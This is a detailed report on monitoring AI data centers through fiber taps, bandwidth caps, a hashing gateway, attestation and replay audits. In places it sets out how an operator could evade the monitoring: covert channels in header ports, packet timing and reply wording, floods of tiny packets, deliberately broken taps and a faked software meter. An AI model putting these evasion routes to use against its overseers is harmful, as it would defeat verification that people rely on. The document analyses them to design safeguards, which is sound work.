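|---|---|---|
| How it works | The chip that routes traffic inside the rack copies a sample of it to a monitoring port | A chip in the cable path cleans up and regenerates the signal, and sends a copy to the monitor |
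| Effect on live traffic | No added delay | About 60 nanoseconds per hop today, probably more at the newest speeds |
| What the vendor must do | Design and make a new version of a proprietary chip, such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch | Add an output that standard retimers lack |
| Main difficulty in a retrofit | Replacing the switch hardware in every rack | Fitting a new part into densely packed copper wiring |

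Light travels roughly 12 meters through fiber in 60 nanoseconds. A message from one accelerator to another through a switch crosses two cables, so a 60-nanosecond delay on each would make it arrive at least 120 nanoseconds later. The delay matters inside a rack because the accelerators exchange small pieces of work many times for each token.

The retimer would be easier for vendors to supply, because more than one company makes retimers and adding an output is a smaller change than making a new switch chip. But both options need a manufacturer, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production. Manufacturers sometimes change their products for one buyer. Credo, which makes high-speed cables and retimers, describes developing a more stable copper cable for a customer that wanted a cluster without link dropouts. That customer was going to buy the cables, whereas a verifier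 would need operators to place the orders or a government to require the feature.

### Installing and testing

The installer has to take a link out of service to splice a splitter into it. An operator can usually move work away from a pod during maintenance, so installing the splitters one pod at a time would limit the disruption. Ideally, each pod's installation would happen when its transceivers are due for replacement.

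Testing should begin before anyone cuts a fiber. Fast links constantly make errors and correct them, and the design by Welch and colleagues tolerates up to 2.4 wrong bits in every 10,000 before correction. A splitter that takes too much light will therefore first increase the number of corrected errors, often while the link still seems to work. The installer can record the error rate and received light for several days, fit the splitter, then take the same readings again and compare them. A known test pattern will show whether the monitor's recorder receives every bit.

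The readings need to continue after installation, because lasers weaken with age and technicians replace failed transceivers. A replacement may be dimmer than the original, or a different type that the monitor can't read. The verifier also needs an alarm for when the fiber to the monitor goes dark, because a break in that fiber stops the record without affecting the live link.

### Interrupted training runs

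Meta's measurements suggest that an average link is a poor guide to a whole data center. In *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters*, John, He and colleagues describe how the company tracks its transceivers and warn that a single failed link can delay a training job across a large cluster. Cankaya reports their figures for the lowest optical power that each module of one representative type received over a day. About one module in a hundred fell below −3.42 dBm, and the worst fell below −8 dBm.

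Credo says a 300-megawatt cluster has more than a million transceivers, so a weak tail of one in a hundred would be about 10,000 modules. Cankaya infers from the spread that even the half-decibel loss of a 90/10 splitter would measurably raise the failure rate, and he prefers 95/5 splitters where they give the monitor enough light. Meta didn't test splitters, and the number of links that would fail depends on how much light each receiver needs.

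Short dropouts matter as well as complete failures. Meta's researchers propose counting how often links are interrupted each year, because even a momentary dropout can halt accelerators that wait for each other. Discussing the company's trials of new optics, Drew Alduino of Meta told an audience that link interruptions matter more than component failures, Converge Digest reported.

Even rare interruptions caused by taps could be expensive at the reference site, which has about 200,000 links between pods. As a rough calculation, suppose taps caused one extra interruption a year on one link in a thousand, and each interruption stopped a site-wide training run for ten minutes. That would be 200 stoppages a year, or about four a week. If the owner writes off the $9.3 billion site over four years, an idle hour costs about $265,000, so the stoppages would cost about $9 million a year. The tap parts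 for all 200,000 links would be a one-time cost of roughly $20 million. Credo, which sells products to prevent dropouts, estimates that a single unstable link costs hundreds of thousands of dollars per event. At that rate, the stoppages would cost more each year than the parts.

An outage at the uplink could cost more per minute. Cankaya estimates that a pod serving customers might earn $100,000 a day. If all 780 pods did so, a failed uplink tap that cut off the whole building would cost about $54,000 a minute, and within 17 minutes the lost revenue would exceed the $885,000 price of the tap parts. Spare taps in parallel would cost little by comparison. The operator might also want a bypass that lets traffic through when a tap fails, as ordinary network equipment often has. A bypass would seriously weaken verification, because the operator could break the tap on purpose and send whatever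 it liked during the repair.

The published tap designs don't specify who would pay for outages. If the operator pays, it has a reason to resist the taps and blame them for every fault, but it has less reason to handle the equipment carefully if the verifier pays. A sensible agreement might use the readings from before and after installation to assign blame. The verifier would cover interruptions above the earlier rate, and the operator would cover faults its own staff caused. The two sides could try this on a few pods before tapping the rest.

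### Prototypes and precedents

Amodo Design has built and measured part of a tap. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, its engineers sent generated traffic at up to 400 Gb/s to a server with a 32-core processor, which had to hash each packet. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, a realistic size for much of the traffic in an AI data center. It fell behind with 512-byte packets and further behind with 64-byte ones, which can arrive at 595 million a second. An operator could exploit this by sending large numbers of tiny packets, because a passive tap can't slow the live link while the recorder catches up.

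The engineers also tried an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. The card is sold for 400 Gb/s links but hashed only about 162 Gb/s because the data had to pass through its memory twice. This result is relevant to a choice engineers considered at the verification workshop. Cankaya reports that they weighed programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, against custom FPGA boards, which are easier to secure.

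Servers are too bulky to cover every link. With one server per storage link, the reference site would need about 50,000, twice as many as hold its accelerators. Cankaya calculates that a mid-range FPGA could parse and hash 400 Gb/s using less than a quarter of its circuits. Amodo plans to try an FPGA next. Amodo's published test covers the hashing but doesn't show a splitter working on a busy link between accelerators.

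Stock exchanges have used complete taps of a similar kind for years. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has dozens of FPGA-based devices that copy traders' messages and stamp each with a precise time. Commercial models do this at up to 400 Gb/s. Regulators rely on such records when they investigate a trade. Infodas, a German company, makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to secret. Infodas configures the chip in a secure facility after manufacture, so the factory can't know what to target with a hidden flaw.

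Cankaya takes these examples as proof that taps already work between parties that distrust each other. They show that the electronics are fast and reliable enough, but the trust problem is different. An exchange installs taps on its own network to watch its customers, who can't get at the equipment. At an AI data center, the operator under inspection owns the building, the power supply and the cables on both sides of the tap. A classified network card protects one government's secrets from outsiders, while a data center tap has to satisfy two sides. The exchange also needs only dozens of devices, while a data center would need splitters on hundreds of thousands of links.

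Some AI operators may already have passive taps for their own use. Niagara Networks' *Visibility Architecture for AI Data Centers* promotes them for security and troubleshooting. A verifier might be able to reuse their splitters, but would need its own recorders connected to them.

### Parts and rollout

Cankaya's worldwide totals for the other parts have the same mismatch as his total for optical switches. The table gives totals recomputed from his parts list for 15 million and 100 million H100-equivalents, with 256 per pod and taps on the storage links and the links between accelerators.

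| Part | Per pod | 15 million H100-equivalents (58,600 pods) | 100 million (390,600 pods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters | 320 | 19 million | 125 million |
| Receivers for storage taps | 64 | 3.8 million | 25 million |
| FPGAs | 4–7 | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million |
| Optical switches | 1 | 58,600 | 390,600 |
| Replacement transceivers, if all links need them | 640 | 38 million | 250 million |

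The true numbers are probably lower. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, and newer chips have more of it per network link. Many links also have suitable transceivers already, and an agreement might cover only the largest sites.

There should be enough splitters, since China Mobile alone planned to buy about 200 million over three years. FPGA production is harder to judge, but Cankaya guesses it is a few million a year. Transceivers are a tighter constraint. Production of the two fastest common types is forecast at about 71 million in 2026, so meeting the smaller estimate would take about half a year's output, and meeting the larger one would take three and a half years'. AI companies are competing for the same parts. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* describes one cloud company's contract for transceivers and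 lasers, which runs until December 2030.

Optical switches are the scarcest part. Meeting the smaller estimate would take slightly more than the whole output forecast for 2029, and meeting the larger one would take nearly eight years of production at that rate. Cankaya thinks makers could expand, because low demand has held back production more than any technical limit has. The forecast also covers the large switches that Google and others use to connect their clusters, while a tap needs only a simple selector that passes one fiber at a time.

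These numbers support Cankaya's order of tapping uplinks first, then storage links, then links between accelerators. Storage taps don't need optical switches, and installation can begin at sites that already have single-mode fiber. For links between accelerators, it makes sense to begin with a few pods that have 100 Gb/s lanes, where a good detector can read a 90/10 tap without an amplifier.

Waiting has mixed effects on those last taps. New data centers increasingly use single-mode fiber throughout, which saves the cost of replacing multimode links, but their lanes are also getting faster, which makes tapping harder. Eoptolink (2026), a transceiver maker, reported in March that modules with 200 Gb/s lanes were ramping up, and demonstrated one with 400 Gb/s lanes. Operators building now could make later taps much easier by choosing transceivers with spare optical power, keeping the number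 of connectors low and leaving room for splitters where the cables meet.

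## Limiting or metering traffic instead of copying it

A verifier that only wants to know whether a site is training large models may not need to copy the site's traffic. It can cap the amount of data that passes between groups of accelerators, which makes training across those groups very slow. Or it can meter the amount and raise an alarm when it gets too high. Neither method requires reading the data, so the operator can encrypt all of it.

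### Why training needs more bandwidth

When several pods answer users, each holds its own copy of the model and works independently, taking in text and sending text back. Pods that train a model together have to exchange gradients after every step, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model itself.

Scher and Thiergart worked out the difference between training and inference traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on pods of 128 H100s. Each of the model's 405 billion gradients takes up two bytes, and a training step lasted about 6.2 seconds. For inference, they used a published rate for reading prompts, 5,000 tokens a second on 16 GPUs, and assumed 17 bits per token.

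Training: 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s per pod in each direction

Inference: 5,000 × (128 ÷ 16) × 17 bits ≈ 85 KB/s per pod

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. An operator could narrow the gap by having pods train separately for many steps before combining their results, and by compressing what they send. Scher and Thiergart guess that each method could cut the traffic a hundredfold, which together would bring training down to 13 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, which would still slow training that uses both methods about a hundredfold and leave enough bandwidth for inference.

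With a cap this tight, loading the Llama model onto a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment has to allow a fast transfer perhaps once every 48 hours. The figure of 17 bits per token also leaves out the labels that chat services add to each token. Even without those labels, a pod at the reference site would send about 6.5 Mb/s, which exceeds the suggested cap because of the pod's size and faster software.

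### Fixed pods and adjustable caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version of this approach, the "fixed set", in 2024. Each chip in a pod could connect at high speed only to the other chips in that pod, and the pod would have only a slow link to the outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an adjustable cap, in which chips check each other's cryptographic identity before exchanging data and a regulator can change how many chips may connect.

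A pod with a fixed set of accelerators is awkward to repair. Accelerators fail regularly in large clusters, so the pod has to accept replacements without also accepting extra chips. An adjustable cap avoids this problem, but attackers could target the mechanism that changes the limit. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect pods that are supposed to be separate.

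Building either scheme into the chips would mean waiting for new chips, but a retrofit can put the limit in the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart propose replacing the links between pods with slower ones and using inspections and cameras to confirm that the slower links stay in place. They rate this as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years.

### Experiments on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real accelerators in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Scher supervised the project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The test used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each server counted the bytes crossing the link and reported the count every 15 seconds.

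| Work | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training that synchronizes every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

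Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a threshold of 1 MB/s separated training from inference on this cluster. Their meter raises an alarm when traffic stays above that rate or exceeds 2 GB in an hour. Image and video generation both stayed under the threshold here, although Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule them out. Image generation came close, however, at only one request every two seconds.

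They also judge that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They give no measured slowdown for training or inference, but their totals allow a rough estimate. The ordinary training run moved just over 10 TB, which takes about 1.4 hours at 2 GB/s and 116 days at 1 MB/s. The run that synchronized every 500 steps moved about 100 GB, which takes 28 hours at 1 MB/s. If its computing also took about 1.4 hours, the limit would slow it by a factor of only about 20, compared with 2,000 for ordinary training. The meter would still help, because a link running constantly at 1 MB/s carries 3.6 GB an hour and would set off the alarm.

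The cluster and most of the models were tiny. Commercial services often spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs in many servers, so the cap would have to go around the whole group instead of each server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU group serving DeepSeek-R1 at full speed, which is already over the threshold. They also describe their meter as trivial to fake, because it is software running on the operator's machines. In that form it is a kind of self-reporting, and a slow cable that an inspector can examine is much better evidence.

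### Limiters for full-size racks

Amodo Design built a hardware limiter at about the same time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it uses programmable network cards to cap traffic at each tray of a rack. They call the prototype a success but give no measurements. When Amodo tried to use a card of this type to hash the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link, the card was too slow. Capping should be easier, since the card only has to count the data and hold back the excess.

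The most detailed plan for a whole site is Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. Each pod in the plan is a single 72-GPU rack, just large enough to serve a model of the largest current size, which Lucid guesses is 6 trillion parameters. A device at the edge of the rack limits traffic to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. This limit is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap because it allows for faster chips, images and the packaging around text. Lucid estimates that the heaviest legitimate traffic would use at most half the limit.

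Lucid makes up for the looser cap with a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, and the racks can't contact each other directly. Training a model ten times the current size would take at least 36 racks if the operator used only the accelerators' own memory, and the random routing would make it very hard to pass intermediate results between racks. Lucid estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times the usual number of GPU-hours. A run that normally takes 69 million GPU-hours would then occupy 720,000 GPUs for about four years.

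Claude generated these estimates for Lucid, and nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. Raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would divide the slowdown by ten. If the operator could choose which racks share a router, the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25, so Lucid wants auditors to assign racks to routers and reshuffle them regularly. The estimate doesn't cover models small enough to train inside one rack.

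Operators would also have to change their software. The racks could only answer requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools would run elsewhere and return results as new requests. A follow-up message would usually reach a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research. For AI agents with very long sessions, the repeated processing could cost far more than the network equipment.

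### Changes in training that weaken a cap

A cap works only while training needs much more bandwidth than inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes how DiLoCo, the method behind the 500-step run in the experiments, cut bandwidth needs 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows as more groups of machines take part, and an operator behind a cap would have to combine many small pods. The published evidence also comes from models far smaller than today's largest. Lucid puts the biggest public runs of this type at about 10 billion parameters.

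According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), fixed sets should bring modest near-term benefits that may fade quickly as these methods improve. Scher and Thiergart think the gap is unlikely to close completely. They also considered training that splits a model's layers among 128 pods, which needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. They calculate that even with a hundredfold reduction from compression and similar methods, their cap would make this training about 2,000 times slower than Meta's Llama run.

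The verifier can lower the cap as training comes to need less traffic, but not below what inference needs, which rises as chips get faster.

#### Larger pods

A cap on traffic at the edge of a pod does not limit work inside it. A pod of 128 H100s would need about six years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. One of Google's much larger TPU pods might finish it in a month, so a cap there would have to apply between smaller groups of chips within the pod. But serving larger models requires larger pods, which can also do more training on their own. A cap therefore has to come with a limit on pod size, and the parties will have to revise both.

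#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, and much less goes into changing the weights. A bandwidth cap is designed to allow inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, concludes that bandwidth limits alone might barely slow this kind of training.

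Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with models that learn mainly from text written by other models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning to later work. Until someone tests a cap on reinforcement learning, it is evidence that a company is not doing large-scale pretraining, the first and most data-heavy stage of building a model, but only weak evidence that the company has stopped improving the models it already has.

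### Caps compared with taps

| | Cap or meter | Taps with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The verifier learns only how much data moved | The verifier keeps hashes, and a checker eventually needs the data and usually the model |
| Cost to the operator | Cheap equipment, but the site loses its fast links between pods | More equipment, storage and computers for replay, but the links keep their speed |
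| Strength of evidence | Makes large-scale pretraining slow, but can't tell one model from another | Can show which model produced an output, if the replay is accurate |
| When rules change | The limit is easy to adjust, but can't allow one training run and block another | The same records can answer new questions |

The low price of a cap leaves out what the operator gives up. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a software version would take engineers a couple of weeks, while Cankaya estimates that parts for internal taps could cost up to 1.5% of the site's cost. An operator who accepts a cap gives up large-scale training at that site, including any that the agreement would have allowed. A company that both trains and serves models would have to separate the two, cap the machines that serve users and monitor the others in a different way. It could no longer move machines freely between the two jobs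 as demand changes. A meter without a cap avoids these restrictions, but it only warns the verifier and doesn't slow traffic.

Capping traffic has an advantage for secrecy because it avoids replay, which requires an evaluation facility that both sides trust. No such facility is ready. Lucid considers avoiding replay the main benefit of its design. With a cap, the operator also doesn't have to make its software produce exactly repeatable results.

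A cap is the better first step when governments have agreed to pause large training runs and need a measure in place within months, and when the site consists of small pods that mostly serve text. It is a poor choice if the agreement allows some training or if the main concern is what approved models are doing. Lui's worry about relying entirely on inference-only verification also applies to caps, since a site fitted only with caps can't support a more permissive agreement later.

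The parties could begin by metering a few pods for several weeks. They could then set the cap just above the site's real traffic instead of relying on the benchmark figures behind the current proposals. They could also fit splitters while the links are out of service for this change. Slower links are much easier to tap. At 1 Gb/s, an ordinary server could hash every packet, so the verifier wouldn't need to rely on samples.

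## Recording traffic without revealing secrets

A bandwidth cap works without reading the traffic, but a tap handles the data itself, so an operator will want to know that the verifier can't use it to steal secrets. Cankaya and colleagues designed their uplink tap, the Secure Gateway Device, so that only hashes reach the verifier. Taps between accelerators are harder to make safe because they may have to keep some of the data itself.

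### What the cables carry

| Cable | What readable traffic would expose |
|---|---|
| Uplink | Customers' prompts, files and the replies; administrators' commands; training scripts; how much business the site does |
| Storage network | Model weights, saved checkpoints and training data |
| Links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results, which reflect the model's architecture, its training method and the data it is processing |

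The amount of traffic can reveal secrets even when the contents are unreadable. Pods that train a model together exchange about two bytes per weight at every step, so anyone who counts the bytes can roughly estimate the model's size. The number of tokens on the uplink tracks sales. Cankaya prices output at $2 per million tokens, and a competitor who knew the token count could estimate a site's revenue the same way.

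The labels that Cankaya wants on transfers between accelerators are sensitive too, because a collection of them would show how many layers a model has and how quickly its training is progressing.

### One packet's route through the gateway

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the packet is encrypted when it reaches the router at the edge of the site. A gateway inside the building decrypts it and passes it to the Secure Gateway Device, which sits between that gateway and the servers. Some sites may not need the decryption step. Cankaya notes that providers typically decrypt customers' traffic nearer to the customer, so it is often readable by the time it reaches the data center.

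#### Rewriting the header

A packet has a header, which is like the writing on an envelope, and a payload, which is like the letter inside. The sender can freely choose some of the numbers in the header, so an operator could use them as a code. One of these numbers is the port, which identifies the conversation a packet belongs to. If port 5000 stood for zero and port 5001 for one, 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 MB of hidden data a day. A server that opens connections from inside the site can typically choose among 28,232 ports, so each connection could carry nearly 15 bits. At the same rate of connections, the server could send out about 160 MB of hidden data a day.

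The device therefore overwrites these fields. It sets unused padding to zero and fills the other fields with random numbers, because an outsider who can guess their values may be able to hijack the connection. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the original sender.

Each connection uses about 200 bytes in the table. At 30 milliseconds per token, a pod that produces 385,000 tokens a second is generating about 11,600 replies at once. An earlier device of this kind tracked 200,000 connections, which is plenty for one pod. The whole reference site would have about 9 million replies in progress, which supports Cankaya and colleagues' suggestion of splitting the work among many devices.

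#### Re-timing

The gaps between packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With 10-millisecond windows on a 100 Gb/s link, an operator could still send about 1.9 kilobits of hidden data a second by varying the number of packets in each window. The order of packets from different conversations could carry much more.

Cankaya and colleagues would fix how many packets each connection sends per window and the order in which connections take turns. Opening and closing connections would then be the main way to signal through timing. The device does not change the payload, so data hidden in the wording of a model's replies still gets through, and finding it requires replay.

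#### Hashing

The device then hashes the payload. It leaves out the header because operators rarely keep headers, and a hash is useless as evidence if the operator can't reproduce the data behind it.

One hash can cover a group of packets. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model sends a 120-token reply followed by a 70-token reply. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator keeps an index of which replies belong to which hash, so it can find the right ones when the verifier asks.

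Hashing packets in larger groups saves storage but makes each check more work. With a separate hash for every packet, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce 200,000 terabytes of hashes a year, and the verifier would need about €3.6 million of hard drives to store them. Groups of 100 packets would cut that to about €36,000.

Finally, the hash goes to the verifier over a dedicated fiber, and the packet goes on to a server. The operator keeps the payload. The model's reply passes through the same device on its way out.

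### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

Whoever picks the random numbers in the headers could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together using a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for instance by sending the other device a hash of it. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

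The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so packets don't have to wait. Each side has a splitter on the gateway's output, so both can check that the gateway used the right numbers.

The operator checks the hashes in a similar way. A splitter on the fiber to the verifier gives the operator a copy of every bit sent. The operator has the original data, so it can compute the hashes on its own machines and compare them with the copy. If a rigged tap sent part of a secret in place of a hash, the copy would not match. Only the verifier therefore needs to trust the hash processor.

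This check has a weakness if the operator does it after the hash has been sent. A hash is 32 bytes long, the same size as a common type of encryption key, so one false hash could leak a key. The hashes pass through the operator's re-timer, and the operator could hold each batch there until it had finished checking, though the published design doesn't require this.

### What a dishonest verifier might try

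#### Guessing the data

Nobody can work backward from a hash to the data, but a verifier could hash likely messages and look for matches. This is easy if each hash covers a single token in a predictable wrapper. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a table of about that many hashes would let the verifier read every reply.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a message has to be to prevent this. They assume a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which can try 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If any token could follow any other, the longest message it could be sure of guessing would have

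log(5.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens.

A thousand chips would raise this only to about 4.5. Real text is more predictable, so the paper repeats the calculation with 1,000 plausible choices for each token and gets about 7. It suggests putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing 100 packets together.

The larger group is safer because stock phrases and computer code may have far fewer than 1,000 plausible continuations. With ten choices per token, a 10-token message has 10 billion possibilities, which the chip could try in 50 microseconds. Even with only two choices per token, a 100-token message has about 10³⁰ possibilities, around two million times as many as 1,000 chips could try in a month.

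Longer groups don't prevent the verifier from recognizing data it already has. It could divide a public collection of books into the same blocks, hash them and search the record of a storage tap. A match would suggest that the operator had trained a model on those books. Cryptographers usually prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash. Replies to customers often contain timestamps and ID numbers that have the same effect if the verifier can't predict them, but a training file may contain no such values. If the operator can choose the ID numbers freely, they also give it another place to hide messages.

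#### Counting and signaling

If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the number of hashes reveals how busy the site is. Cankaya and colleagues also allow for hashing everything sent within a set period, which would give the same number of hashes on a quiet day as on a busy one. The drawback is that one second of traffic from a busy pod contains about 385,000 tokens, so checking a single hash could involve thousands of replies.

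A rigged hash processor could send correct hashes and still signal to the verifier through their timing or order. The operator's re-timer removes the timing signal. Cankaya also proposes sending the hashes in batches at fixed intervals, in the same order as the original traffic. A splitter after the re-timer lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't changed any hashes there.

#### Altering the traffic

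The gateway is an active tap, so a verifier who controlled it could edit what passes through. For example, the verifier could sabotage a training run by changing an administrator's command. The operator guards against this with a splitter on each side of the gateway, which lets it compare what went in with what came out. The comparison detects tampering but does not stop the altered packet, so the operator should confirm important commands by a second route before acting on them.

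#### Taps that keep real data

These safeguards depend on the verifier receiving only hashes. If taps between accelerators store the sampled data itself, a sample of gradients or partial results could reveal a lot about a model. Cankaya says that collecting records in batches would require storage that both sides trust and joint supervision of its retrieval. An operator might reasonably accept the uplink tap long before it accepts taps between accelerators.

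### What has been designed and tried

Cankaya and colleagues have specified where the gateway sits, what it does to each packet and how each side checks the other. Their Python simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, a twentieth of the estimated uplink traffic of one busy pod. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, though, because Google has handled 37 Gb/s of internet traffic in software on a single server, which would be enough for almost 50 pods.

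Google's software and the packet-rewriting devices built by other engineers each had to satisfy only one owner. Nobody has yet combined the rewriting, hashing, shared random numbers and mutual checks in hardware, or had security specialists attack the result. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to run a model, an FPGA-based gateway and one server to check the record. The demonstration would test the traffic handling but not the physical security of a large site, including the side channels that bypass the cable.

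### Traffic that the operator can't read

Ordinary encryption inside the building is manageable because the operator holds the keys. The operator can store them with the data and give both to the evaluation facility once the keys are no longer in use. Keys look random and could hide messages, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate them by coin flip as well. The verifier's device would then have the keys, which gives the operator another reason to watch everything that device sends out.

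Confidential computing makes recorded traffic harder to read later. It runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts data whenever it leaves. It is meant to protect customers and model owners from whoever runs the machine, so the operator never sees the keys. If the chip discards the keys at the end of a session, even its manufacturer can't recover them. A tap would still produce valid hashes of the encrypted traffic, but nobody could later decrypt it.

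AI companies have good reasons to want this protection. Anthropic cites keeping model weights safe from thieves and proving that users' data stays private. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends the same protection for weights and training code. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service in which neither Cohere nor its cloud provider can read customers' prompts. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them.

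Adoption is still limited. Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks, and that accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between chips. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference as a service.

Internal traffic may not stay readable for long, however, because newer hardware can encrypt it. NVIDIA's B300 servers can encrypt the links among eight GPUs. In tests described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, confidential computing reduced tokens per second by 1% to 7.5%. The newer Vera Rubin rack encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, VentureBeat reports.

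### The case for attestation

Advocates of on-chip verification see it as a better way to monitor a data center. Its central feature is attestation, in which a chip proves what it is and what software it has loaded. NVIDIA puts a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory. Before a protected job starts, the GPU signs a report on its own state, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares the report with a list of approved versions. The model's owner releases the key to the weights only if the report passes.

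The same method can show which model is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the approved software contains hashes of the expected model files and loads only weights that match them, so users can verify the model by checking the software.

Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls. An operator could then prove that a model has certain safeguards, or a certain general architecture, without revealing its weights or all of its code. Aarne also argues that there are commercial reasons to adopt the technology, because it reassures customers and lets companies continuously show regulators that they are meeting security rules. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, similarly argues in the talk *Improving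 Safety with Privacy* that attestation and encryption can support strong safeguards without giving the provider broad access to users' data.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a dedicated monitoring processor for each accelerator, inside a tamper-evident enclosure. Anyone could inspect the design for backdoors, and the processor would automatically check that the rules were being followed, so auditors wouldn't need to see the model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Adding it to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be faster.

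Attestation has a particular advantage in copper-wired racks such as Vera Rubin, which can attest to their own software but are hard to tap.

### Limits of attestation

The verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and, in NVIDIA's case, the service that checks the reports. An American regulator might accept this, but China would have little reason to trust NVIDIA about an American data center, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China. Cankaya thinks this reliance may be unacceptable between hostile states.

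An operator under inspection could also attack the chips physically, since it has them in its own building and has plenty of time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent work that ties attestation to evidence that the machine is a specific, registered one in a secured data center. That evidence would convince a verifier only if someone other than the operator helped secure the building.

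Attestation also leaves gaps in the record. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a report from one chip reveals little about a training run that uses thousands. The check normally happens when a job starts, so it doesn't record everything the program later does. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that the protection doesn't cover network and storage security outside the sealed area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using attestation to verify work on AI accelerators still needs research and development.

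### Choosing how to handle encryption

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tapped links unencrypted | The record is readable without trusting a chip maker | Insiders and intruders could read the traffic | Existing sites, especially under agreements between rivals |
| Store the keys for later | The links stay encrypted in daily use | The operator must guard the keys, and the method fails if confidential computing hides them | Sites with ordinary internal encryption |
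| Rely on attestation | The operator can keep data and models hidden | The verifier must trust the chip maker and guard against physical tampering | National regulators; racks that are hard to tap |

Cankaya argues that leaving the links unencrypted reduces privacy less than it seems to, because confidential computing protects customers from an operator who might copy their data, and an uplink tap records everything that leaves the site. But someone has to check the record to discover a theft, and the tap doesn't stop an employee from reading prompts inside the building. Customers who bought a service because its operator couldn't read their data would get a weaker guarantee.

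The approaches could in principle be combined. Attested software inside the chip could encrypt a copy of each session key so that only the evaluation facility could decrypt it. The operator still couldn't read the traffic, and the facility could check the tap's record. But both sides would again have to trust the chip maker, which the gateway doesn't require.

At the reference site, the simplest choice is to leave the tapped links readable or, if the operator already uses ordinary encryption on them, to store the keys. The agreement should require the operator to get consent before turning on confidential computing for those links, since this change of settings could make the record unreadable. For new racks, the two sides should settle these terms before the operator promises customers that nobody else can read their data.

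## Checking the record against the operator's account

The taps give the verifier a long list of hashes, while the operator keeps the data that was hashed. In an audit, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and the operator has to account for them. Nobody has built the facility where audits would take place, but researchers have tested the hardest step, which is rerunning a model to see whether it gives the recorded reply.

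### An audit from start to finish

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out the procedure in most detail:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them to the evaluation facility over a fiber that carries data in only one direction.
2. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes and a description of each job, including the model, the prompt and the software settings.
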